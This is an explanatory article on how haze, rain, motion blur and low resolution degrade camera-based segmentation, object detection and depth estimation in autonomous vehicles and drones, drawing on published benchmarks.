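# How Blur, Rain and Haze Affect Camera Perception in Autonomous Vehicles and Drones

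## How blur, rain, haze and low resolution change a camera image

Autonomous cars and drones use cameras to identify nearby objects and judge their distance. A camera records only the light that arrives during a short exposure, and weather, darkness and speed alter that light or blur the image. Degradation is any change between the scene and the stored image that removes or distorts detail. The physics of fog, the most studied case, comes from meteorology and dates from the 1920s. Computer vision researchers, who build programs to interpret images, began studying it seriously only in the late 1990s.

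These vehicles interpret camera images with neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of example images. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class label such as road, person or sky, which marks out the surface the vehicle can drive on. Object detection puts a box around each car, cyclist or traffic light and names its class. Depth estimation computes the distance to the scene at every pixel, from one image or several. All three tasks depend on small local differences in brightness and colour, such as the edge between a grey coat and a grey wall. Blur, rain, haze and low resolution reduce, smear or hide these differences.

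### Haze and fog

Particles and droplets in the air scatter light. Some of the light travelling from an object towards the camera goes astray on the way, and some daylight from the sky bounces into the camera's line of sight and adds a pale veil, which meteorologists call airlight. The standard formula combines the two effects:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness that the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would have recorded in clear air. A, the atmospheric light, is the brightness of the fog itself, seen at the horizon. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, from 0 to 1. It depends on the distance d to the object and on the attenuation coefficient β, which is larger in thicker fog. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so t falls exponentially with distance. In a colour image,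 the formula applies to red, green and blue separately.

The coefficient β determines visibility. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Measurement of Visibility*, defines the meteorological optical range as the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Setting the transmission t to 0.05 and solving for distance gives almost exactly 3/β. A fog with β = 0.03 per metre therefore has a visibility of about 100 m. At 50 m in this fog, the transmission is exp(−1.5), or 0.22.

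Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a wall in this fog, both about 50 m from the camera. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, let the coat have a brightness of 40, the wall 120 and the fog 200. The camera records about 164 for the coat and 182 for the wall. The airlight adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out of the difference, which falls from 80 levels to 18, or 22% of the original. At 20 m the same pair would differ by 44 levels, and at 100 m by only 4. A car just ahead may therefore look nearly normal while everything farther down the road in the same picture fades into pale grey.

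Koschmieder showed in 1924 that the contrast of an object against the horizon sky declines exponentially, as a beam of light was already known to do. Narasimhan and Nayar built on that work in *Chromatic Framework for Vision in Bad Weather* (2000) to recover colour and depth from pairs of foggy images. Droplets in fog and haze, unlike air molecules, scatter all visible colours about equally, so the same β applies to every colour channel, and the colours of one point in different fogs should all lie on a single plane in colour space. They tested this by photographing one scene in three densities of fog and another in three densities of haze. The recorded colours deviated from the predicted planes by about 0.3 degrees on average. They developed the theory further in *Vision and the Atmosphere* (2002). It has since become the usual basis for adding artificial fog to clear images and, when inverted,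 for removing fog from real ones.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the same formula for haze and fog because the physics is essentially the same. Fog is defined as having a visibility under 1 km, which puts β at about 0.003 per metre or more. They note that the formula treats the fog as uniform and gives the atmospheric light one value across the whole image. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because at night street lamps and headlights each light up their own patch of fog.

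Many perception experiments report β, but it is a physical quantity only when distances are in real units. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) sets β between 0.4 and 3.6, while a well-known set of foggy street scenes uses values up to 0.02. These ranges can't be compared directly, because the UAV paper computes relative depth on a scale from 0 to 1. Its β only sets how severe the synthetic fog is.

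### Rain in the air and rain on the glass

A falling raindrop's appearance depends on its distance from the camera. Near the camera, a drop is large enough to leave a visible streak, because it falls several centimetres even in a hundredth of a second. Farther off, where nearly all the drops are, they are smaller than a pixel and blend into a mist. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) physically simulated rain to add it to real driving pictures. They calculated that, for one common driving camera, only 1.24% of drops cover a full pixel in rain of 50 mm per hour.

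For the distant drops they use the haze formula again, with a transmission of exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d), where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d the distance in kilometres. At 50 mm per hour, about 81% of the light gets through at 50 m and 65% at 100 m, so a downpour veils the scene much less than the fog in the example above. However, WMO warns that the simple link between transmission and visibility holds for fog droplets and is less dependable for rain.

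A falling raindrop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens that gathers light from about 165 degrees of its surroundings, so its brightness is roughly an average over much of the scene, often including the sky. Against a dark road it shows up as a bright streak. A longer exposure makes the streak fainter, because the drop covers any one pixel for only a small part of the exposure and the background supplies the rest of the light. On this basis, Garg and Nayar argued in *When Does a Camera See Rain?* that the right camera settings could remove rain from a picture without altering the rest of the scene. Measurements from Columbia University agree with their model. As exposure time increased from 8 to 125 milliseconds (ms), the visibility of rain fell by a factor of about four, in inverse proportion to the square root of the exposure time. Vehicles can seldom use this method because long exposures blur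 everything that moves.

Drops that land on the lens cover or windscreen degrade the image in a different way. *Adherent Raindrop Modeling, Detection and Removal in Video* (You, Tan and colleagues, 2015) reports that a clear drop acts like a fish-eye lens and contains an image of the surroundings, shrunk some 20 to 30 times. Because the camera focuses on the road, this small image blurs into a smooth blob. The paper models the recorded brightness as (1 − α) times the light from the scene plus α times the light through the drop, where α is the share of the light's path that the drop covers. Where α reaches 1, the drop hides the scene completely. Around the drop's rim, or throughout a small and badly focused drop, α stays below 1 and the scene shows through faintly. In light rain these drops hardly move. The fastest drop observed in the study, on a car at 30 km/h, moved at 0.01 pixel per second.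 A drop can therefore hide the same part of the scene for many frames, and a camera on the roof usually has no wiper to clear it.

Rain also wets the road and darkens the scene. *Clear Roads, Clear Vision*, a survey by Galshetwar, Hambarde and colleagues (2025), describes a widely used rain model that adds a layer of streaks to the haze formula and then blends in the patches that water hides, but it does not represent puddles or reflections. Tremblay and colleagues' physical simulation also left out wetness, reflections and dim light, so they added these with a neural network that had learned from photographs how rainy scenes look.

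The mist formula may account for only a small part of the contrast lost in rain. In an experiment with controlled artificial rain, *The Impact of Rain on Image Quality* (2025) reports that rain of 38 mm per hour cut contrast by as much as 70% at 30 m and lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 45% at 40 m. For the same rainfall, the formula of Tremblay and colleagues predicts a contrast loss of only about 10% at 30 m, so most of the measured loss must come from something else. Streaks and water on the camera are the obvious candidates, though artificial rain may also differ from the natural rain the formula was meant for.

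### Motion blur

A camera adds up light for as long as its shutter is open. If an object's image moves across the sensor in that time, each point of the object leaves a short line instead of a dot. The length of the line in pixels is the object's sideways speed times the exposure time times the focal length in pixels, divided by the distance to the object. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) uses this formula for vehicle cameras. The focal length in pixels is the number by which the ratio of an object's size to its distance is multiplied to get its size in the image.

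A motorcycle crossing a junction at 15 m/s (54 km/h) moves 15 cm during a 10 ms exposure. At a distance of 20 m, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels smears it over 0.15 × 1,000 / 20 = 7.5 pixels. The rider's body, perhaps half a metre across, is only 25 pixels wide at that range, so the smear is nearly a third of its width. This focal length is realistic. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), the front cameras used for nuScenes, a large driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, have a 70-degree field of view. For an image 1,600 pixels wide, that gives a focal length of about 1,140 pixels.

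The vehicle's own movement also blurs the image. The blur is slight straight ahead and grows towards the edges of the frame. At 30 m/s and with the same exposure, a parked car 10 m ahead whose image lies 400 pixels from the centre smears over about 12 pixels. Drones also rotate and vibrate, which shifts the whole frame at once.

Rain and dusk make all of this worse because they reduce the light. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) lists the few ways a camera can compensate, each with a drawback: a longer exposure adds motion blur, higher signal amplification adds noise, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. If the aperture is fixed, the choice is between blur and noise. Under a rain cloud, automatic exposure normally lengthens the shutter time until the picture is as bright as before. If half the light is gone and the amplification stays the same, the exposure time doubles, and the motorcycle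 smears over 15 pixels. In nuScenes the exposure could go up to 20 ms, as in this example, according to Scale AI's *nuScenes by Motional*.

Exposure time is harder to choose in the dark. For *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022), researchers mounted four cameras together, each with a different exposure time, and photographed fast-moving objects by the light of a single dim lamp. The short exposures were noisy and the long ones were blurred. No exposure time gave a clean image, and a detector using any single exposure produced false alarms and badly placed bounding boxes.

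### Low resolution

Resolution sets how many pixels an object covers. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall at 100 m is 1.7 × 1,000 / 100 = 17 pixels high and about 5 wide. Halving the resolution, by using a cheaper sensor or by shrinking the image so that the network runs faster, reduces this to 8.5 pixels high and 2 or 3 wide, the same size as if the pedestrian were 200 m away. Each new pixel averages four old ones, so the gap between the legs or the outline of the head merges with the background. Many detectors then work on an internal grid with cells 8 pixels across, where the whole person occupies about one cell.

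Engineers choose a camera's resolution, so unlike the weather, it stays the same from day to day. Low resolution also makes the other degradations more harmful, because 17 pixels may be enough to detect an object at strong contrast but not at a fifth of that contrast.

### How researchers measure the damage

Segmentation scores are based on intersection over union (IoU). For one class, IoU is the number of pixels labeled as that class in both the network's output and the correct labels, divided by the number labeled as that class in either. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network labels 90 pixels as person, 70 of them correctly, the intersection is 70, the union is 100 + 90 − 70 = 120, and the IoU is 58%. The mean IoU over all classes is called mIoU. Each class counts equally, so a network that segments road and sky perfectly can still have a poor mIoU if it fails on poles and bicycles.

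Detection is usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box passes a threshold, often 50%. Lowering the confidence required to report an object brings in more true objects and more false alarms, and average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number per class. mAP is the mean over classes, and in some tests also over several IoU thresholds. Depth estimation is scored by AbsRel, the average of the absolute depth error divided by the true depth, so an estimate of 23 m for a car at 20 m contributes 0.15. Higher is better for mIoU and mAP, and lower is better for AbsRel.

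Two more scores are used for image restoration, which computes a clean-looking picture from a degraded one. Both compare the result with a clean original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared difference between pixels and is measured in decibels, with higher values meaning a closer match. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and reaches 1 for identical images.

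Neither metric accounts for which parts of an image matter on a road. A restored image of 1,600 by 900 pixels could match the original perfectly, except that the distant pedestrian of 17 by 5 pixels has vanished into a background 80 levels brighter. Its PSNR would still be about 52 decibels, which indicates a nearly flawless match.

### Lost information and unfamiliar information

Most driving images available for training show clear weather. A network trained only on these, called a clean-trained model, has not seen fog, in which people look pale grey and cars have no dark shadows beneath them. Such a difference between training images and the images in use is called domain shift. A new city or a new camera also causes it, and so does synthetic degradation, the fog or rain that researchers add to clear images by computer, to the extent that it differs from the real thing. Under domain shift,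 a segmentation network still labels every pixel, without marking the bad labels as guesses.

A network can therefore fail on a degraded image because the information is gone, or because the information is there in a form the network has never learned to use. *On the impact of rain on computer vision in automotive applications* (Brophy, 2025) treats imaging in rain as a communications problem. The scene is the message, the air and the camera are the channel, and the network is the receiver. In the first kind of failure the channel destroys the message, and in the second the message arrives but the receiver cannot decode it.

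Fog can make an image unfamiliar to a model and can also remove information from it, as the example of the coat and the wall shows. At 50 m the two differ by 18 brightness levels, more than the noise of a decent camera by day, and the pedestrian's outline is still in the file. If a model trained on clear images misses the pedestrian, the likely cause is that foggy images are unfamiliar to it. At 200 m the difference is only a fifth of a level. The camera stores whole numbers, so the coat and the wall get the same value, and no later computation can tell them apart. The loss is gradual between these distances. At 100 m, where the difference is 4 levels, noise may hide a pedestrian of 17 pixels, while a lorry remains detectable because its signal is spread over thousands of pixels and the noise averages out.

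The other degradations also leave some information recoverable and destroy the rest. The rim of a raindrop lets some of the scene through, but its centre blocks the view completely in that frame, although an earlier frame or a second camera may have captured the missing patch. Slight motion blur leaves most of an object's shape recoverable, but longer blur erases any detail finer than its length. Shrinking an image permanently discards detail. A neural network can fill such gaps plausibly because it has learned what streets tend to look like. The result will often be right, but the added detail is based on streets in the training data, not on evidence from the current scene.

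Retraining can roughly separate the accuracy lost because the degradation destroyed information from the accuracy lost because the network had not learned to handle such images. Researchers can train the same network on degraded images, test it on other images with the same kind of degradation, and compare it with the model trained on clear images. Any accuracy the retrained network recovers must come from information that was still in the degraded images. The remaining gap to the accuracy on clear images is an upper limit on the loss caused by destroyed information, because a better network or more training data might reduce it further.

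## How much segmentation and object detection lose

Segmentation networks trained on clear images lose about 13 to 22 points of mIoU in dense synthetic fog, and one widely used network lost 45 points in real bad weather. The figures differ partly because researchers test in two ways.

### Paired tests and real weather

In a paired test, researchers add synthetic blur, rain or haze to a labeled clear image and run the same network on both versions. The scene and labels stay the same, so any drop in score comes from the degradation. However, the result depends on how realistic the synthetic degradation is.

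The best-known paired set is Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to Cityscapes, a set of daytime street images from 50 European cities with labels for 19 classes. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool applied the fog formula with β set to 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which corresponds to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m. The fog relies on the Cityscapes distance maps, which have holes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, point out that the simple filter used to fill the holes misses the borders between objects, so the fog there can have the wrong thickness. A later version follows the borders more closely.

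Real-weather datasets avoid these errors and include effects that renderers often leave out, such as wet roads and snow cover. But researchers can't photograph the same traffic in both fog and sunshine, so they compare scores on different images, often taken in different countries with different cameras. Some of the difference in scores therefore comes from factors other than weather.

### Segmentation in synthetic fog

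*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) lists the mIoU of many standard networks on Foggy Cityscapes. BiSeNetV2 and DDRNet are small and fast, and the other three in this table are larger.

| Network | Clear | 600 m visibility | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| DDRNet | 77.8 | 66.1 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 79.6 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 61.6 |
| SegFormer | 81.0 | 70.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
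| Mask2Former | 83.5 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 70.8 |

For all five networks, more than half of the total accuracy loss occurs in the lightest fog, where visibility is 600 m. An object 50 m away keeps 78% of its contrast at that visibility, so the fog removes little information from the part of the road that matters most. The early loss must come mainly from the networks' unfamiliarity with fog, and perhaps partly from rendering errors. The network that Leta and colleagues trained on fog supports this explanation, because it loses only 2.5 to 2.8 points between clear air and the densest fog. Some other networks in their comparison lose accuracy more evenly as the fog thickens.

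### Segmentation in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

Before 2021, the real-fog datasets with detailed labels were tiny. Foggy Zurich had 40 labeled images and Foggy Driving had 101. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) released 4,006 labeled images, about a thousand each for fog, night, rain and snow. The images come from video recorded in Switzerland, and only from stretches where the condition was intense.

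Bad weather also makes labeling hard, because a person may not be able to tell what a grey patch is. The ACDC annotators worked in two stages. They first labeled the bad-weather image, leaving out every pixel whose class was in doubt. Then they used a clear-weather image of the same place, matched by GPS, and the surrounding video to fill the gaps and correct mistakes. The pixels that changed between the stages form a mask of regions that a person could not read reliably from the bad-weather image alone. Labeling one image took 3.3 hours on average.

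The table gives the mIoU of three networks on the ACDC test images, trained either on clear Cityscapes images or on ACDC.

| Network | Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | clear | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| RefineNet | ACDC | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | clear | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
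| HRNet | clear | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

HRNet scores 80.4 on Cityscapes, so the clean-trained version loses 45 points on ACDC. Training on ACDC recovers about 40 of them, so by the retraining test described earlier, most of the information was still in the images. But the 40 points include any gains from learning about Swiss streets and the ACDC camera, so they overstate the share due to weather.

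The three networks also rank almost in reverse order when trained only on clean images. HRNet is the best of them after training on ACDC and the worst without it. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that such a large network overfits to Cityscapes, learning details specific to that dataset. A high score in clear weather is therefore a poor guide to which network will perform well in rain.

Real fog seems to hurt segmentation more than synthetic fog does. A DeepLabv3+ trained on clean images scores 45.7 in ACDC fog and 61.6 in the densest synthetic fog. The ACDC images also differ from Cityscapes in country and camera, so the 16-point gap doesn't measure how unrealistic the synthetic fog is.

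Scores on ACDC have risen slowly for networks trained on its labels. The highest score in a comparison that Leta and colleagues published in November 2026 is 78.4, from ViT-Adapter, a network with over 320 million parameters. Mask2Former scores 77.3, about 6 points below its score on clear Cityscapes images. HRNet had a similar gap five years earlier.

Methods that learn from labeled clear images and unlabeled bad-weather images have improved much faster. The best of eight such methods scored 45.7 in 2021. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9, and *Ultra* (2026) 73.0. *ICM* (2026) starts from DINOv3, a large network pretrained on general images, and scores more than 1.9 points higher than the earlier methods it is compared with. Scores are still lowest at night. The network of Leta and colleagues scores 64.6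 at night and between 74.0 and 78.6 in fog, rain and snow.

### Nineteen degradations compared

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2020), Kamann and Rother applied a range of corruptions, including blur and noise, to Cityscapes and other datasets. They found that more accurate networks were usually also more robust, but the ACDC results a year later contradicted this for real weather. Simple image editing could not simulate rain well enough, so Tremblay, Halder and colleagues used their physical rain renderer to measure losses of about 15% in object detection and 60% in segmentation.

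Wang and colleagues applied 19 degradations to the 500 Cityscapes validation images, using Tremblay and colleagues' rain renderer, the improved fog and new simulations of snow and darkness. They tested panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects, so that two overlapping pedestrians count as two. They scored it by panoptic quality, which multiplies the average IoU of matched objects (those with an IoU above 50%) by a factor that falls with every miss and false alarm.

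The best network, OneFormer, scored 68.5 on the clear images with ConvNeXt-L as its backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image.

| Degradation | Mildest level | Heaviest level |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.4 | 11.5 |
| Snow | 50.1 | 20.5 |
| Defocus blur | 52.6 | 25.6 |
| Motion blur | 55.7 | 28.6 |
| Drops on the lens | 38.5 | 31.6 |
| Rain | 60.9 | 36.6 |
| Compression | 59.8 | 43.8 |
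| Fog | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| Strong light | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| Mud on the lens | 66.7 | 64.7 |

Noise and drops on the lens did the most harm, and mud, strong light and excessive sharpening the least. This ranking depends heavily on the chosen levels, because Wang and colleagues used separate presets for each degradation and did not match severity across them. The heaviest fog has a visibility of 150 m, which drivers meet every winter, while the heaviest rain falls at 200 mm per hour, four times the downpour in the earlier example. Blur and noise follow the arbitrary levels of a software library. Even within one degradation, a higher level does not always do more harm. OneFormer scored 42.0 with the middle level of lens drops, better than with the mildest. The table is best read row by row. For instance, rain of 50 mm per hour lowered the score by 11% from its clear value, and 200 mm per hour lowered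 it by 47%.

The choice of network mattered as much as most of the degradations. Averaged over all degradations, OneFormer reached 55.9, while Panoptic-DeepLab, an older design with a ResNet backbone, reached 33.0. Their published scores in clear weather are only 7 points apart. With sensor noise at the mildest level, OneFormer averaged 55.7, EfficientPS 28.1 and Panoptic-DeepLab 14.6. Wang and colleagues credit the transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the image to each other. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, since ConvNeXt, the backbone that did best, is a convolutional network, which works on small neighbourhoods. OneFormer also has five to nine times as many parameters as the other two, and size and pretraining may explain as much of its lead as design does.

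The study also found that OneFormer's panoptic quality correlated more closely with SSIM (0.96) than with PSNR (0.81), two measures of image quality. Strong light gave some of the lowest PSNR values but hardly affected segmentation. Brightening every pixel changes the pixel values a lot but leaves the edges in place.

### Object detection in fog, rain and darkness

In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) directly compared the effects of rendered and real rain on object detection. They trained the detector YOLOv3 on KITTI, a set of clear-weather driving images, and tested it on versions of those images with rendered rain and fog. Its mAP fell from 77.5 to 69.0 in rain and to 34.2 in fog. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 67.3 to 23.1 in fog. The team also trained YOLOv3 on nuScenes, which contains real rain and night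 scenes, and it scored 66.8 by day, 60.2 in rain and 41.7 at night.

The losses in rendered rain (8.5 points) and real rain (6.6 points) are close, but the nuScenes detector's training data included rain and the KITTI detector's did not. Rain in nuScenes also varies in strength and is often light, so the average loss is a poor guide to the loss in a cloudburst.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, controlled the rain instead. They drove towards a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track in Virginia with rain towers along the road, and ran five detectors, as published, on 1,231 images. Their measure is the farthest distance at which a detector finds the object reliably. For each image they multiply the box's IoU by the detector's confidence, a number from 0 to 1, and find the distance up to which this product stays above a threshold with a given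 probability. They then average this distance over many thresholds.

| Condition | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60–105 m | 14–27 m |
| Rainy day | 43–87 m | 8–35 m |
| Rainy night | 4–37 m | 5–24 m |

Each range runs from the worst to the best of the five detectors. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking, a car at 50 km/h needs about 28 m to stop on a dry road, so the pedestrian distances leave little or no margin. These distances are cautious, because the average includes strict thresholds and a detector may report a person from farther away with low confidence. The test had no clear night, so the effects of darkness and rain cannot be separated. The rain rate is also uncertain, because the paper gives 64 mm per hour in one place and 20 and 40 in another.

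The detectors' ranking by range changed with the weather. Deformable DETR had the longest range for the car on a clear day, 105 m, and the shortest on a rainy night, under 4 m. GLIP had the shortest range on the clear day and the longest on the rainy night.

### Low resolution

Few tests vary resolution alone, so the best evidence comes from comparing objects that fill many pixels with objects that fill few. In daytime rain, Deformable DETR's average precision for the car fell from 0.92 to 0.49 when the car was small in the image, but only from 0.96 to 0.85 when it was large. GLIP's fell from 0.31 to 0.08 for the small car and from 0.96 to 0.92 for the large one. Based on the earlier pixel calculation, a camera with half the resolution should show these losses at about half the distance.

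In clear weather, lowering image resolution may only slightly reduce accuracy on large objects. Wang and colleagues halved the width and height of the Cityscapes images to 1,024 by 512 pixels, and OneFormer's panoptic quality on them was 67.2 or 68.5, depending on the backbone, compared with its best published score of 70.1. But panoptic quality averages over all objects, so a loss of two or three points could be concentrated in the distant ones.

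### Which objects disappear, and whether confidence falls too

Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition in ACDC and compared the results by class. Fog gave the worst results for people, riders and bicycles. The IoU for person was 53.5 in fog, against 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. For bicycle it was 40.1 in fog and 69.4 in snow. They attribute these low scores in fog to the combination of low contrast and the few pixels that distant objects occupy. The road, a large surface that begins right in front of the car, still reached 93.8 in fog. Snow cover instead led to confusion between road and pavement, and at night traffic signs and dark buildings were affected most.

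Networks trained on clear images segment thin objects poorly in bad weather. One such network, DeepLabv2, had an IoU of 19.7 for poles and 22.1 for riders on ACDC, compared with 71.9 for road. Poles are hard to segment in clear weather too, so these scores do not show how much of the difficulty comes from the weather.

In fog and snow, camera-based detectors seem to miss objects more often than they raise false alarms. Mirza and colleagues base this claim on earlier studies and do not count the two kinds of error for cameras. They add that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, tends to produce false alarms instead because the beams bounce off snowflakes and droplets. Noise in dim light can also cause false alarms in cameras, as the four-camera experiment showed. In segmentation, the distinction between misses and false alarms largely disappears, because a network that misses a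 pedestrian labels those pixels as something else, such as wall or road.

Misses are closely tied to confidence because a vehicle usually ignores detections below a fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.4. Jiang and colleagues tracked a car on a motorway and found that YOLOX's confidence in it was at least 0.90 nearby but fluctuated beyond about 70 m, once dropping to 0.24. A threshold of 0.4 would have removed the car from the output at that moment, as if the road were empty. Detector confidence therefore falls as the image gets harder, but the planning software may never receive the low scores that would warn it.

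Segmentation confidence is usually measured by the softmax score, the share that the network assigns to its chosen class when the shares of all classes add up to 1. Sakaridis and colleagues tested whether this score identifies the regions that annotators could not read. Their metric gives higher scores for low confidence in those regions and high confidence elsewhere. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8 with softmax confidence, lower than the 70.0 it scored with constant full confidence. Perfect knowledge of the unreadable regions would have given 73.3. A method trained specifically to find them also fell short of constant full confidence, at 52.0 against 53.0. These 2021 results concern where confidence drops within an image, and leave open whether the average over a whole image might still warn of bad conditions.

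### From perception errors to driving errors

A lower mIoU matters only if the vehicle drives worse as a result. Many recent tests skip intermediate scores such as mIoU and evaluate networks that turn camera images directly into a driving plan. Some of these are vision-language-action models, which combine a large language model with image input.

Most of these tests are open-loop, meaning the network plans a path for a recorded scene and the plan has no effect on the next image. Such tests can hide camera failures. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that some planners tested this way barely got worse when researchers blanked out their cameras, since the car's own speed and direction predict most of its next few seconds. They also tested planners on NAVSIM, which simulates each plan for four seconds and scores it from 0 to 100 for safety and progress, although other road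 users do not react. Blur, dimming, compression and noise each lowered the score of the largest version of ReCogDrive by less than 2 points from 90.9 on clear images. AutoVLA fell from 89.5 to 80.4 when they halved the brightness. In snow, 17 of 55 pairs of networks ranked in the opposite order from their order on clear images.

Average error can also hide large changes in individual plans. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran the driving model Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes. Heavy synthetic fog raised its average position error only from 2.00 to 2.09 m, yet 47.3% of the plans moved by more than 5 m. However, this distance appears to combine the shifts of all 64 points in a plan, so 5 m can mean as little as 0.6 m at each point. Even faint noise with no measurable effect on accuracy moved 18.8% of the plans by more than 5 m.

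*Hidden Hazards* (2026) places the degradation over a hazard in the car's path and compares this with a matched degradation that leaves the hazard visible. With the hazard concealed, two of three driving models kept their speed or accelerated, while the third slowed down. A sudden degradation did little harm to safety if the model still had clear earlier frames. This test was also open-loop.

In a closed-loop test, the network steers the vehicle, so one error changes the next image and mistakes can build up. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model, one of them fine-tuned, in normal conditions and with wet ground, mud, sun and raindrops. Each version drove three times per condition, and both completed every run in normal conditions. In the other four conditions, the version without fine-tuning failed in 11 of 12 runs by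 colliding, oversteering or leaving the road. The fine-tuned version completed all 12, though with raindrops its average distance from the intended path was 44% larger than in normal conditions. Three runs per condition are too few to tell whether sun is worse than mud, but the difference between one completed run and twelve is too large to be chance.

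## How much depth estimation loses

A vehicle that has recognised a lorry ahead must also work out whether the lorry is 40 or 60 m away. A camera records brightness but not distance, so software has to infer depth from a pair of images, a single image, or an image combined with scattered laser measurements. Blur, rain and haze interfere with each method at a different stage.

### Stereo, single-camera depth and depth completion

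Two cameras mounted side by side capture the same object at slightly different places in their images. Stereo software takes a small patch of the left image, searches the same row of the right image for the most similar patch, and measures the shift between the two in pixels, called the disparity. The distance to the object is the focal length in pixels times the gap between the cameras, divided by the disparity.

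With two automotive cameras 23 cm apart, each with a focal length of about 2,670 pixels, a car at 50 m has a disparity of 12.3 pixels and a car at 100 m has a disparity of 6.1. If the measured disparity is one pixel too small, the estimated distances are 54 m and 120 m, so the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. *RobuSTereo* (2025), which tests stereo matching in real rain, fog and snow, counts a disparity as an outlier if it is off by more than 3 pixels or 5%. For this camera pair, a disparity 3 pixels too small at 50 m gives an estimate of 66 m.

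Fog reduces contrast, so a patch of grey wall matches neighbouring patches along the row in the other image almost as well as its true counterpart, and the search can pick the wrong patch. A water drop on one lens has no counterpart in the other image. Rain streaks close to the cameras appear in different places in the two images, and even a correct match between them gives the distance to the rain. Motion blur smears both images in much the same way, so patches may still match, but less precisely. Halving the resolution halves every disparity, so a one-pixel mismatch at 50 m causes the same 20% depth error as one at 100 m at full resolution.

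A single image does not determine depth, because a small car nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Monocular depth estimation, which uses one camera, relies on cues that a network has learned from many examples, such as the usual size of a car, the way asphalt texture becomes finer with distance, and how high in the picture an object meets the road. Blur and low resolution wipe out the fine texture, and fog hides the point where the tyres touch the ground. Haze can also supply a false cue. Distant hills look paler than near ones in clear-weather photographs, so a car 30 m away that haze has made pale may resemble one much farther off. Many monocular networks give only relative depth, which is the order and proportions of the scene without a scale, but a vehicle needs metric depth, which is in metres.

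Depth completion starts from lidar, which gives accurate distances at scattered points. A network then uses the camera image to fill the gaps, for instance by extending the distance of three points on a van to the whole van. In fog and rain, droplets in front of the car create false lidar points, and the network spreads their distances over the surfaces behind them. *MetricAnything* (2026) describes a test vehicle in rain and fog whose lidar produced many false points or missed critical objects completely.

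### Why rain and haze mislead training from video

Accurate depth labels are expensive, so many monocular networks learn without them. In self-supervised training, one network estimates the depth of every pixel in a video frame and another estimates how the camera moved before the next frame. From the two estimates, a program calculates where each pixel should reappear in the next frame, fetches the colour it finds there, and rebuilds the first frame from these colours. If the depth is wrong, the program fetches colours from the wrong places and the rebuilt frame differs from the real one. Training reduces this difference, which a common version defines as

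0.15 · |I − Î| + 0.425 · (1 − SSIM(I, Î))

where I is the real frame and Î the rebuilt one. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that a point in the scene keeps its brightness from one frame to the next.

A rain streak breaks the assumption that a point seen in one frame is also visible in the next. Reflections on a wet road are more misleading because they do reappear. The mirror image of a tail lamp lies as far below the road surface as the lamp is above it, and between frames it moves like a real object at that depth. The training signal therefore rewards a network for predicting that the road surface is lower than it is.

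Haze changes a point's brightness as the car approaches. In the earlier example of a dark coat in fog, the coat's brightness drops only from 112 at 20 m to 107 at 18 m. Haze does more harm by reducing the contrast between the coat and the wall behind it, because fetching the colour of the wrong one then adds little to the training loss. At 100 m the added loss is no larger than noise, so the loss hardly differs between a right depth and a wrong one.

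In *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions*, Gasperini, Morbitzer and colleagues (2023) tested Monodepth2, a standard monocular depth network, on nuScenes. Trained only on clear daytime video, it had an AbsRel of 0.137 on clear days, 0.173 on rainy days and 0.283 at night. Adding rainy and night-time video to the training data raised its AbsRel to 0.411 on rainy days and 2.33 at night, which means that the average error at night was more than twice the true distance. Because the added video included both rain and darkness, this result doesn't show how much of the harm came from rain alone.

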